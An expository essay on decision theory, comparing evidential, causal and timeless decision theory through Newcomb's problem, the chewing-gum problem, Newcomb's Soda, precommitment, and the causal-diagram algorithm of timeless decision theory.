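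He also describes a case by Weiner in which acting on a correlation could be fatal. Your friend is bleeding at the bottom of a mineshaft. Some people are robots without knowing it, and robots have rockets in their heels that fire when they need to rescue someone. All robots jump into mineshafts to save people, and almost no humans do. Jumping would be good evidence that you have rockets, but it would not give you any.

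### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT have a reply known as the tickle defence. A gene would most plausibly get people to chew gum by giving them a craving, and you can usually tell whether you have one. Suppose that 95% of people who crave gum have CGTA, whether or not they give in, and that 5% of people without the craving have it, whether or not they chew. If you notice a craving, you already know that you probably have CGTA, and chewing is no further evidence of it. Your risk of dying is about 85% if you chew and 95% if you don't. If you notice no craving, it is about 12% if you chew and 15% if you don't. A follower of EDT who knows whether she has the craving will therefore chew the gum.

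This reply assumes that the gene works through a desire and that you know your own desires. In the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses doubts about both assumptions in the smoking version. Bas van Fraassen suggested that the gene might affect whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replies that you would then be choosing only whether to *try* to smoke, and trying would not be evidence of the gene.

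Schwarz accepts this answer but is more worried about self-knowledge. Following EDT means choosing the best act given your actual beliefs and desires, whether or not you know what they are. He imagines a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that everyone with the gene would rather smoke and have cancer than not smoke and be free of it. You don't have the gene, but you don't know this. Not smoking would be very good news, because everyone with the gene smokes. Under EDT, you should therefore give up a harmless pleasure. Schwarz thinks the story seems coherent, but he isn't fully convinced.

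The philosopher Ellery Eells developed a more general defence, which Huttegger examines in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023). Eells assumed that a hidden cause can lead a rational person to act only by giving her certain beliefs and desires. A fact about one's own beliefs and desires is called a metatickle. Once she knows these facts about herself, her act gives her no further evidence about the hidden cause.

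The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. The Predictor must have relied on something about how you think. If you already know your own beliefs and desires, your choice gives you no further evidence about whether the million is there, so two-boxing is better by $1,000. Eells's version of EDT therefore recommends chewing the gum and taking both boxes.

Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, argued that deliberation might not get that far. Suppose you lean toward whichever option currently has the higher conditional expected utility, and your choice becomes weaker evidence about the box as you grow more certain of what you will do. If you begin undecided, one-boxing is strong evidence of a million, so you lean toward it. As you grow more certain, the probability of a full box if you take one box gets closer to the probability if you take both. When the difference falls to 0.001, the options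 have equal conditional expected utility and you stop, almost sure that you will take one box.

Huttegger replies that a careful person would not stop thinking just because her options were tied. Her choice is still correlated with the contents of the box, so she may still have something to learn about herself. In his model, she continues until the correlation disappears and ends up certain that she will take both boxes. He doesn't claim that this reconciles EDT with CDT in every case, since the two can still conflict when someone expects not to be fully effective as an agent. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* also objects that even if deliberation removed every correlation that does not reflect a cause, it would not always lead to the right act in problems where that act is not dominant.

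The tickle defence doesn't help one-boxers. If it fails, EDT can imply that they should avoid gum that would protect them, and if Eells's version succeeds, EDT implies that they should take both boxes.

### What separates the two cases

Nozick asked one-boxers why they reject dominance in Newcomb's problem but accept it in cases like the gum problem. Gibbard and Harper thought the two problems had the same structure. Yudkowsky finds a difference by asking what people would want to commit to beforehand.

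Precommitment means binding yourself in advance to a later act, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the Sirens. Suppose a follower of CDT could make resolutions she was unable to reconsider. If she heard about Newcomb's problem before the Predictor made its forecast, she would resolve to take only the opaque box. Her resolution would help cause a favorable forecast, and with a 90% accurate Predictor it would raise her expected payoff from $101,000 to $900,000. But she would have no reason to resolve to avoid gum, because that would not change her genes and would deprive her of the protection gum provides.

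The two cases therefore differ even under CDT, although a follower of CDT chooses the dominant act in both. This might be only a matter of timing, since you can make a resolution before the Predictor's forecast but not before you have genes. Yudkowsky describes another case that removes this difference in timing.

### Newcomb's Soda

In Newcomb's Soda, you take part in a clinical trial of two sodas. Chocolate Soda gives people an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and Vanilla Soda gives them one for vanilla. Each soda goes to a random half of the subjects, and nobody tells you which one you drank. You then choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Everyone who drank Chocolate Soda later receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of earlier subjects who ate chocolate ice cream, 90% had drunk Chocolate Soda, and of those who ate vanilla, 90%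 had drunk Vanilla Soda.

Under EDT, the options are worth

Chocolate ice cream: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Vanilla ice cream: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

These are the same figures as for one-boxing and two-boxing, so a follower of EDT eats chocolate. A follower of CDT eats vanilla, because vanilla gets her an extra $1,000 whichever soda she drank.

Suppose you can commit to a flavor before you drink the soda. Your commitment has no connection with the random procedure, so the chance of Chocolate Soda is 50% either way.

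Commit to chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

Commit to vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

A follower of EDT would choose chocolate if she waited, but she would rather commit to vanilla in advance. If she expects to eat chocolate otherwise, she should be willing to pay up to $1,000 to bind herself to vanilla. Even before anything settles which soda she will get, she has no reason to commit to chocolate, the act that would be good news. The problem therefore differs from Newcomb's in more than timing.

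The ordinary tickle defence doesn't apply, because nobody can feel the desire that the soda produces. A follower of EDT could still question the $900,000. If she were certain she would eat chocolate whichever soda she had drunk, her choice would be no evidence of which one it was, and the figures for earlier subjects would not apply to her. But then vanilla would be better under EDT too, so she could no longer be certain she would eat chocolate.

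Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box and one took both. All four chose vanilla, though one of the one-boxers said chocolate at first. The sample is small, but it shows that people can favor one-boxing without reasoning as EDT requires. Nozick's proposal to weight causal and evidential expected utility can't easily explain this pattern, because the stakes are the same in the two problems. If the evidential difference of $799,000 outweighs the causal difference of $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, it should also outweigh it in the ice cream problem.

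The three one-boxers made the choices they would have wanted to commit to in advance, which is called dynamic consistency. A follower of EDT lacks it in Newcomb's Soda, and a follower of CDT seems to lack it in Newcomb's problem.

### Whether CDT is really inconsistent

A causal theorist can object that followers of CDT don't change their minds about what they want. People do change their minds in a well-known puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is equivalent to a 34% chance of playing the first pair. If you have these preferences and will receive $2,400 if you win a draw with a 34% chance of success, you would pay a penny before the draw to replace that prize with the 33/34 chance of $2,500. If you then won the draw, you would pay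 another penny to switch back.

A follower of CDT doesn't reverse her preferences this way in Newcomb's problem. She always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing. She wants to bind herself before the forecast is made because only then can her resolution affect it.

Yudkowsky replies that a follower of EDT could make the same kind of excuse, by saying that eating vanilla after she has drunk the soda is worse news than committing to vanilla beforehand would have been. He thinks that if this doesn't excuse her, the difference in causal effects shouldn't excuse a follower of CDT. He would ask only whether people who make the same choice at different times get different results. In Newcomb's problem they don't, because the Predictor foresees a last-minute decision as reliably as an early commitment.

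Yudkowsky admits that this argument barely hides the original disagreement. A causal theorist will say that someone who resolves early causes the million to be there, while someone who decides late only receives it.

He therefore turns to a broader condition, reflective consistency, which means not wishing, by your own standards, that you used a different decision procedure. Suppose a program that follows CDT can rewrite its own code and expects to face Newcomb's problem, but the Predictor has not yet examined the program. It can keep its present rule or add an exception to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Adding the exception would cause the Predictor to expect one-boxing, so by CDT's own standards the program should add it. A person who follows CDT has no such reason to change how they choose in the gum problem, though someone with CGTA may wish for different genes.

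Someone who follows CDT would not welcome the change if she valued causal reasoning so highly that no prize could compensate for abandoning it. Yudkowsky calls this person reflectively consistent, but only trivially, because she values the procedure itself and not just what it gets her.

Rewriting also has a limit, since it makes a follower of CDT more like Gloria but not completely like her. Yudkowsky argues that a follower of CDT who might face any decision-determined problem without warning would adopt a completely general rule and become like Gloria. But a comment on the LessWrong essay *Can you control the past?* points out that she would still ignore correlations that existed before the change. If she adopts her new rule on Tuesday and the Predictor examined her on Monday, CDT gives her no reason to make the rule account for Monday's forecast, so she would take both boxes even if the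 Predictor had foreseen everything she would think on Tuesday.

### Paying not to know

If you follow CDT, you can also have reason to avoid true information. In another version by Yudkowsky, the Predictor is never wrong and usually decides whether to fill the opaque box before you choose. But 10% of the time it waits until you have chosen and fills the box only if you took it alone. If you don't know which will happen, one-boxing has a 10% chance of causing the million to appear. That chance is worth $100,000, far more than the $1,000 you give up, so under CDT you take one box. The Predictor foresees this when it moves first, so you always get $1,000,000.

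Before the Predictor does anything, a friend offers to tell you whether it will move first. If a follower of CDT hears that it will, she will take both boxes and get $1,000. If she hears that it won't, she will take one box and get $1,000,000. Her expected payoff after learning the order is

0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900

She should therefore be willing to pay up to $899,100 to stop her friend from telling her. Yudkowsky considers this a terrible sign in a theory of choice, because people can normally ignore information they have no use for, but a follower of CDT knows that she won't ignore it. A one-boxer can't cite this in favor of EDT, though, because followers of EDT also pay to avoid information, such as a look inside the opaque box.

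### Selling boxes to followers of CDT

A follower of CDT still gains money in Newcomb's problem, but Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a problem where she loses her own. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer can buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe that the seller's predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer can't randomize her choice in a way the seller can't predict.

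Any box you buy has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average. Since you would lose an average of $0.25 by buying it, a follower of EDT buys neither box.

A follower of CDT reasons that nothing she does now will affect what is in the boxes. At least one of them contains money, because the seller can't have predicted that she would buy both. The probabilities she gives to the two boxes being full must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. That box has a causal expected value of at least

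0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

and she buys a box. As soon as she has paid, she realizes that it is probably empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she says she will cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT knows that on Tuesday she would buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, and she cannot commit herself not to. She therefore pays the $0.20, although she could have kept all her money by refusing both offers.

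The seller needs only a small advantage over chance, so her scheme can work even if, as two-boxers might reply, nobody can predict them very well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in each box instead of $3. A follower of CDT will still value one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, while the box the follower buys is worth only about $0.95 on average. Choosing by tossing an unpredictable coin would help, because the seller could not tell which box the buyer would pick. But if the seller could tell when a buyer was using a coin and would then empty both boxes, a follower of CDT would choose without the coin and lose money as before.

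In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT has the excuse that she loses her influence over the money when the forecast is made. That excuse is also weaker here, because nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday. She just treats Tuesday's choice as a fact to predict on Monday and as something to decide on Tuesday.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the original offer a devastating counterexample to the usual form of CDT, but they also describe a way to avoid the loss and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A buyer could consider several sets of probabilities for the boxes, rather than just one, and judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. Each box is probably empty according to one of those sets, so she would buy neither. The offer is therefore stronger evidence against the usual form of CDT than against two-boxing.

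### Plans and resolutions before TDT

Other philosophers had already argued that people should keep to a good plan without having to bind themselves. Edward McClennen analyzed a game in which Row decides whether to trust Column, and Column then decides whether to exploit Row. The table lists Row's points first.

| | Column is fair | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts Column | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
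| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by exploiting, whatever Row does. Row foresees this and plays safe, so each gets 2 points, although both would do better if Row trusted Column and Column played fair. Column could give up some points for a device that prevents exploitation and get, say, 2.8 points instead of 3. Someone who plans around her own future choices like this is called a sophisticated chooser. McClennen thought it was better to be a resolute chooser, who carries out the plan to play fair without the device and keeps the 0.2 points. This works only if Row can tell that Column is resolute. If Row plays safe anyway, a fair Column gets only 1 point.

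David Gauthier defended a similar idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with people who share that disposition, and rational to act on it when the time comes. He later applied this approach to Newcomb-like problems, proposing that people should evaluate whole plans instead of single decisions.

One difficulty is deciding when the plan begins. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the rule that you should follow whatever plan CDT would have favored just before your first decision. Suppose you decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the Predictor examines you on Friday, and you choose your boxes on Saturday. On Thursday, the best plan under CDT includes one-boxing, so under this rule you should take one box. Without the peppermint, your first decision would come after the Predictor examined you, and you should take both boxes, but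 it is hard to believe that the peppermint could matter.

Derek Parfit raised a more basic objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill your children unless you open your safe. You take a drug that makes you very irrational for a while, so his threats stop working. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make what you do under its influence rational. Similarly, a two-boxer can agree that becoming a one-boxer before the forecast would be wise and still think that one-boxing is irrational.

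Yudkowsky has to accept part of this objection, since his own Alphabetical Box problem also makes it worth giving up good reasoning. He therefore counts reflective inconsistency against a theory only in decision-determined problems. Parfit could still say that a useful disposition can lead to a bad choice even in those problems. Yudkowsky responds by looking for a general theory that gives the profitable choices and rests on principles appealing in their own right. CDT would then be a special case of that theory, and we would have less reason to call one-boxing useful irrationality.

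### What the new theory has to do

The cases so far give five requirements, and neither standard theory meets them all. Eells's version of EDT doesn't either.

| Requirement | CDT | EDT | Eells's version of EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box in Newcomb's problem | No | Yes | No |
| Cooperate with an exact copy of yourself | No | Yes | No |
| Chew the gum | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choose well without needing precommitment | No | No | No |
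| Agree with CDT in action-determined problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A list of exceptions could meet the first three requirements, but it wouldn't help with a new problem. A general theory needs one rule that treats the Predictor's forecast as depending on your choice and the gene as independent of it, even though both were settled before you chose.

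## How timeless decision theory computes a choice

Yudkowsky bases his rule on causal diagrams, a standard tool for working out what an action would cause. He adds nodes for the unknown results of calculations and treats your decision as one of those results. In these diagrams, the forecast in Newcomb's problem depends on your choice, but the gene in the chewing-gum problem does not.

### From blog posts to a paper

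Yudkowsky defended one-boxing in January 2008, in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, but didn't publish the theory behind his answer. Later that year he wrote several posts about free will, and he later said that TDT was their hidden background. In one of them, he argued that your upbringing helps determine which person makes a decision, but that the decision is still up to that person. TDT's algorithm uses the same idea in one of its steps.

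By 2009, people on the forum LessWrong were referring to TDT as if they knew what it was, and one commenter complained that nobody could make sense of these references to unpublished work. Wei Dai, another contributor, saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, and combined ideas from the forum with some of his own in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai also asked why Yudkowsky hadn't mentioned earlier that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, which would have saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky answered on August 19, 2009, with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which he described as a list of starting ideas that a well-prepared reader could use to rebuild the theory. His long paper followed in 2010, and Altair's compact formal version in 2013.

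### Causal diagrams

In a causal diagram, each node stands for something that could have turned out in more than one way, and each arrow runs from a cause to one of its direct effects. Yudkowsky takes these diagrams from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and explains them with a larger version of the wet sidewalk example. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery.

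To find the probability of any combination of these facts, you multiply together one factor for each node, and each factor depends only on the nodes with arrows into it:

p(season) · p(rain | season) · p(sprinkler | season) · p(wet | rain, sprinkler) · p(slippery | wet)

Suppose a quarter of all days are summer days, 80% of those are dry, and the sprinkler is on during 30% of those dry days. When it is dry and the sprinkler is on, the sidewalk is wet 99% of the time, and a wet sidewalk is slippery 80% of the time. The probability of a dry summer day with the sprinkler on and a wet, slippery sidewalk is then 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 4.8%.

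No arrow runs directly from the season to slipperiness, so once you know how wet the sidewalk is, you learn nothing more from the season about how slippery it is. Wetness is said to "screen off" slipperiness from the season.

If you pour a bucket of water over the sidewalk, you intervene on the wetness node. To model this, you cut the arrows into that node from rain and the sprinkler, which means deleting the factor p(wet | rain, sprinkler), and set the node to "wet". The other factors, including the one for rain, stay the same.

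No diagram can include every cause. Rain, for example, depends on more than the season, so each node also has a leftover term for the influences the diagram omits. The multiplication above gives correct answers only if these leftover terms are independent of one another, a requirement called the Markov condition.

Yudkowsky gives an example of what goes wrong when a causal diagram omits a common cause. Someone rolls a die, writes the number on two slips of paper, and sends them in sealed envelopes, one to Mongolia and one to Neptune. At each place, a helper rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. A diagram with no connection between the two sums implies that you can't learn anything about one from the other. But if the sum in Mongolia is 10, the number on the slip must be at least 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. The leftover terms for the two sums both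 include the number on the slip, which breaks the Markov condition. You can repair the diagram by adding a node for that number, with an arrow to each sum. Once you know the number, you can't learn anything more about one sum from the other.

### Two calculators and an unknown product

Now suppose each place has a calculator set to multiply 678 by 987. You inspect both calculators transistor by transistor and confirm that they work. You haven't done the multiplication yourself, but someone reliable tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you consider these equally likely.

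With the dice, reading the slip and knowing everything else about the starting conditions removes any connection between the two places. If the same were true of the calculators, you would have to treat their displays like two separate coin tosses. You would then see a 25% chance that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 and the one on Neptune shows 669,168, so a ticket that paid $100 in that event would be worth $25 to you. Yudkowsky points out that you wouldn't pay even 10 cents for it, because two working calculators don't give different answers to the same problem. But you would happily pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 *or* Neptune shows 669,168, because one of these is certain to happen. Under the faulty diagram, the chance is only 75% and the ticket is worth about $1.58.

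More physical detail doesn't help, as Altair shows with a short proof. In his version, Mayan engineers and Chinese mapmakers who have never heard of each other build machines and multiply the same two numbers. Let s₁ and s₂ be the physical states of the machines, o₁ and o₂ their outputs, and c any common physical cause that we might have overlooked. The cause c can affect an output only through the state of a machine, so

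p(o₁, o₂ | s₁, s₂) = p(o₁ | s₁) · p(o₂ | s₂)

whatever c is. Once you know the states of both machines, the diagram makes their outputs independent again, which is the wrong answer.

Both displays depend on the product of 678 and 987, which you don't know. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for that product, with an arrow to each display. The node represents logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a computation whose definition you already know. Someone who could instantly see every consequence of their beliefs would have no such uncertainty and would not need the node.

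The new node behaves much like an ordinary hidden cause. If you see one display, you learn the product and therefore what the other display shows. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* also considers three slightly unreliable calculators that multiply 123 by 456. If two of them show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, you would conclude the answer is probably 56,088, just as you would infer a cause from several of its effects.

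Some statisticians would object that a product is a fixed number and can't have a probability. Yudkowsky replies that a number inside a sealed envelope is fixed as well. On his view, a probability describes what somebody knows, and anyone who has to bet on the product needs a number to put into the expected utility formula. He adds that he isn't claiming that abstract products exist somewhere and push calculators around. The node only records how your uncertainty about one display is connected with your uncertainty about the other. (Whether it makes sense to *intervene* on such a node is a harder question, and the next section takes it up.)

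The node has to stand for a fully specified computation. Multiplication has no single result until you specify the numbers, but 678 × 987 has the same result everywhere. Likewise, a style of reasoning has no single result until you specify what the reasoner believes and wants.

### A decision with causes

An intervention cuts every arrow that leads into the node, so it appears to have no cause. Yudkowsky thinks this is safe only when the decision to intervene has no connection with the rest of the diagram. For example, a researcher testing whether wetting a sidewalk causes rain should toss a coin to decide when to pour the water. If she picks the moment herself, she may wait for a shower to stop, and her results will then link pouring water with dry weather. Medical researchers use coin tosses or computer-generated numbers to assign patients to treatments for the same reason.

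People's decisions have causes, and sometimes the same reasoning happens in more than one place. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, whose mind runs as a computer program, so he can be copied exactly. The Predictor copies Andy just after 7 a.m. and puts the copy through Newcomb's problem in identical surroundings. It then fills the opaque box only if the copy took that box alone. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. His choice and the copy's are like the two calculator displays. An onlooker who knew Andy's complete state at 7 a.m. might still not know what he would choose, but she would know that he and the copy would choose the same.

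Bob, who follows CDT, watches a thousand of the Predictor's games. Whenever a player takes only the opaque box, Bob correctly predicts that it contains a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he cuts the causal arrows leading into his choice in the diagram and concludes that taking only the opaque box wouldn't change what it contains. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should use one diagram for everyone else and another for himself. Bob can answer that he also uses the ordinary diagram to predict his own choice, and cuts the arrows only to work out what his act would cause, which is the purpose of an intervention. The example doesn't refute CDT, but it suggests intervening at a different node.

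### The algorithm

TDT starts from an ordinary causal diagram of the situation and proceeds as follows.

1. Add a node for the result of the computation you are now carrying out in order to decide.
2. Draw arrows from this node to your own act and to everything else that carries out, simulates or predicts the same computation.
3. Take as given what you know about the starting state of your deliberation, including your beliefs, wants and habits of thought.
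4. For each option, set the result node to that option by hand, cut any arrows into it, and work out how probable each outcome would be.
5. Choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Next to the causal formula, this gives

CDT: EU(a) = Σ u(x) · p(x | do(act = a))

TDT: EU(a) = Σ u(x) · p(x | do(result = a), start)

where "result" is the result of your computation and "start" is what you know about its starting state. Altair describes the relationship in terms of what each theory does to the diagram. In EDT, you use the diagram as it stands. In CDT, you cut the arrows that lead into your act. In TDT, you first add the result node and then treat that node as CDT treats the act, so Altair considers the theory an addendum to CDT.

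The third step deals with influences such as genes and education, which may affect both your decision and other things you care about. They can affect the decision only through your starting state, so once you know that state, learning your result gives you no more information about them. This resembles the tickle defence, which Eells extended to Newcomb's problem to argue for taking both boxes. Yudkowsky disagrees because, as with the calculators, you can know everything about the starting state without yet knowing what it leads to, and the forecast is still connected with that unknown result.

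The TDT formula also refers to the result of the calculation in which it is used. A program that ran itself to find this result would never finish, because each run would start another. Yudkowsky avoids this regress by having the program assume each possible result in turn. It works out what would follow if the computation returned "one box" or "both boxes", then returns the answer with the better consequences. To let the formula refer to itself, he uses a technique from the logician Kurt Gödel.

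### Newcomb's problem with a 90% Predictor

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the result node to your act and to the Predictor's forecast, and another runs from the forecast to the contents of the opaque box. No arrow runs from your act to the contents, so in this diagram, as two-boxers claim, picking up a box has no effect on what is inside the other one.

Suppose the forecast matches the result of your computation 90% of the time, whatever that result is. If you set the result to "one box", the forecast is probably "one box", and if you set it to "both boxes", the forecast is probably "both boxes".

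The expected payoffs are then the same as under EDT, $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so you take one box. If you intervened on the act instead, you would cut the arrow from the result to the act, and the forecast's probability would not change. This is the causal calculation, in which taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

The Predictor doesn't have to run an exact copy of you. It may have a shortcut, just as the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, as a schoolboy, is said to have found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. Yudkowsky imagines a Predictor that simulates Andy in rooms with walls of many colors, but not the green of the real room, and finds that 999 out of 1,000 simulated Andys take one box. Andy has no reason to care about the color of the walls, so the Predictor can be very confident that he will take one box in the green room too.

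If someone can prove that the Predictor's shortcut always gives the same answer as your own reasoning, Yudkowsky uses a single node for both. If the shortcut is only usually right, he draws an arrow from your result to the forecast and gives it a probability. The arrow points this way because a change in your computation would change the forecast, but a mistake in the forecast would not change your computation. You might also not know which computation the Predictor uses. For instance, a Predictor that reproduces your reasoning 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin would be right 0.8 + 0.1 = 90% of the time, and the expected payoffs would be the same as before.

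Under TDT, the Predictor's good record does not by itself justify taking one box. Suppose the Predictor ignores how you reason, checks only whether you studied philosophy, and is still right 90% of the time. Your education is part of your starting state, so the result node has no arrow to the forecast. Setting the result to "one box" would not change the contents, so you should take both boxes. The cutoff for one-boxing has the same form as under EDT but uses different probabilities. The chance of a full box must be more than 0.1 percentage points higher when you *set* the result to "one box" than when you set it to "both boxes". A follower of TDT therefore needs a belief about how the Predictor works to justify taking one box, while a follower of EDT needs to know only how often it is right about people like them.

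### Chewing gum

In the chewing-gum problem, the CGTA gene makes people prone to throat abscesses and makes them chew gum, which protects against the abscesses. Yudkowsky begins by asking how the correlation between the gene and chewing could survive. If everyone followed CDT, they would all start chewing as soon as they learned that gum is protective, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. He therefore supposes that people without the gene follow a simple form of EDT and avoid gum, while people with the gene reason differently and chew it.

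The gene then affects *which* computation takes place in someone's head but not the result of either computation, just as a factory can set which numbers a calculator multiplies but can't change what 678 × 987 equals. There is also no arrow from either result back to the gene.

Suppose you don't know whether you have the gene, and your credence that you do is 50%. Setting your result to "chew" or "avoid" leaves this figure unchanged, so your risk of dying of an abscess is

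Chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%

Avoid: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

You chew the gum, as you would under CDT.

Yudkowsky also explains why deciding to avoid gum would not be good news for Louie, who has the gene and reasons like the other people who have it. Louie might wish he had decided to avoid gum, since people who avoid it rarely have the gene. But if his way of reasoning led him to avoid gum, it would lead everyone who reasons as he does to avoid it too. Avoiding gum would then no longer be a sign that someone lacked the gene, and people with the gene would die more often. When Louie finds himself deciding to chew, he should still conclude that he probably has the gene, but not that a different decision would have removed it.

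Nozick challenged readers to say how the two problems differ. In timeless decision theory's diagrams, the difference is that the result of your reasoning influences the Predictor's forecast but not your genes, even though both are settled before you act.

Altair uses a parasite, *Toxoplasma gondii*, to make the same point about EDT. He supposes, without claiming that it is true, that infection makes people love cats and also gives some of them serious symptoms. Let s be the small utility of loving cats and B the large disutility of the symptoms. Under EDT, you should love cats only if

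s / B > p(symptoms | love cats) − p(symptoms | don't love cats)

If the symptoms are 100 times as bad as loving cats is good, you should give up cats whenever cat lovers are more than one percentage point more likely than other people to have symptoms. Altair objects to any such threshold, because loving cats can't infect anyone.

### The prisoner's dilemma, with a copy and with a stranger

When you play against an exact copy of yourself, the result node has arrows to both your act and your copy's. If you set the result to "cooperate", you both cooperate and you get 3 points. If you set it to "defect", you both defect and you get 1, so you choose to cooperate.

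For other opponents, Altair adds a node for each way they might be deciding. In his simplified diagram, the opponent's act depends on two nodes, one for the result of TDT and one for "not TDT". He writes out the expected utilities and finds that the dominance argument no longer holds, because the opponent's probability of cooperating now depends on what you choose.

The condition for cooperating is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose the opponent carries out the same computation as you with probability t. Otherwise they decide in some unrelated way and cooperate with probability n. With the usual payoffs,

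Cooperate: 3t + 3n(1 − t)

Defect: t + (1 + 4n)(1 − t)

Cooperating is better when t is more than (1 + n) / (3 + n). If the unrelated opponents always defect, n is 0 and the cutoff is about 33%. If half of them cooperate, it is about 43%, and if all of them do, it is 50%. The cutoff rises because you could exploit the unrelated opponents who cooperate by defecting.

Now suppose you know that the other player always cooperates. Their act has no connection with your result, so t is 0 and n is 1. Cooperating gets you 3 points and defecting gets you 5, so you defect. Under TDT, you cooperate only when, according to your diagram, cooperating makes the other player more likely to cooperate. You don't do it to reward a kind opponent or to follow a general policy of being nice. Many people will dislike this answer, but someone who would feel bad about exploiting a kind opponent has different payoffs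 from the ones in the table.

TDT also differs from some computer programs that cooperate with copies of themselves. Altair mentions a program by Vladimir Slepnev that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Given enough time to search for proofs, it cooperates with other versions of itself, even if their code is not identical. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gives up points that a follower of TDT would take. When Altair wrote, nobody knew whether a program of this kind could fully match TDT.

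### What the theory leaves open

Yudkowsky's paper describes the core of the procedure in words but puts off a formal statement of the algorithm. He wanted to add significant steps, related to Richard Jeffrey's idea that a decision should still look best once you expect to make it, but thought he should first work through a problem that showed why they were needed.

The paper also doesn't explain how to assign probabilities to unknown results. Yudkowsky writes that, for the moment, "ask a human mathematician" will do. He calls his treatment of imperfect prediction somewhat ad hoc, because such diagrams are good at representing chains of physical causes but not uncertainty about proofs. He would want to replace his method if someone found a case where it gave a high probability to a knowably improbable situation.

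The hardest gap to fill is how to treat people who reason similarly but not identically. For example, Mary might ask whether chewing gum would maximize Mary's expected utility, while Norman asks the same question about Norman. Strictly, these are two computations with different inputs. Yudkowsky suggests that they are in a sense one computation, since we can replace both names with "I". Treating them as one seems reasonable when both people have the same evidence about gum. It is much less clear that this works for two strangers in a prisoner's dilemma, who may share only some steps of their reasoning.

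Altair's version is more compact but has the same gap. To apply TDT to a large diagram, he would find all the nodes that show the result of a calculation, group those that show the result of the same calculation, and give each group a common parent. He acknowledges that no mechanical procedure existed for deciding where these parents belong or what probabilities to attach to them. Some other process would also have to supply the original causal diagram. This matters in practice because the theory's advice in both Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma depends on an arrow that somebody has to decide to draw.

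Yudkowsky replies in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that CDT is no better off. In his view, causal theorists take for granted the probabilities of what would happen under each act, while he at least says something about how to construct them. This is a fair point about the general theories, but it is less persuasive for Newcomb's problem, where a causal theorist needs to know only that the act doesn't affect the contents of the box, which nobody disputes.

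### The five requirements

TDT takes one box, cooperates with an exact copy and chews the gum, which meets three of the requirements for a new theory. It also agrees with CDT in action-determined problems, where the outcome depends only on what you actually do. In these problems, the result node affects the outcome only through your act, so setting the result has the same effects as setting the act.

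The remaining requirement is to choose well without needing precommitment. A follower of TDT gains nothing by binding herself to one-boxing before the Predictor's forecast, because she would take one box anyway and expects $900,000 in both cases. In Newcomb's Soda, the soda she drank affects her starting state, but her decision doesn't affect which soda she drank. Vanilla ice cream is therefore worth $1,000 more to her than chocolate both before and after she drinks, so she never wants to change her plan.

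It is less clear that TDT solves Parfit's hitchhiker. Yudkowsky claims that TDT, with a properly drawn diagram, solves about 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen, including this one. But if the hitchhiker, once home, treats her rescue as a fixed fact, she has no more reason to pay than a follower of CDT or EDT. To reach Yudkowsky's answer, she has to ask what the driver would have done if her computation had resulted in not paying, even though she can see that he drove her home. The steps above don't make clear which facts she may hold fixed. Yudkowsky acknowledged that some problems remained open and thought that Dai's approach, which became updateless decision theory (UDT), might have solved one of them.

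### How it differs from evidential decision theory

TDT gives the same $900,000 and $101,000 as EDT, but the two theories are different. The table compares the probabilities that each theory uses, assuming, as before, that 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers have the gene.

| | How you work out the probabilities | Chance that the opaque box is full if you take one box, and if you take both | Chance that you have the gene if you chew, and if you don't |
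|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Learn that you performed the act | 90%, 10% | 95%, 5% |
| CDT | Set the act by hand | The same for both | The same for both |
| TDT | Set the result of your computation by hand | 90%, 10% | The same for both |

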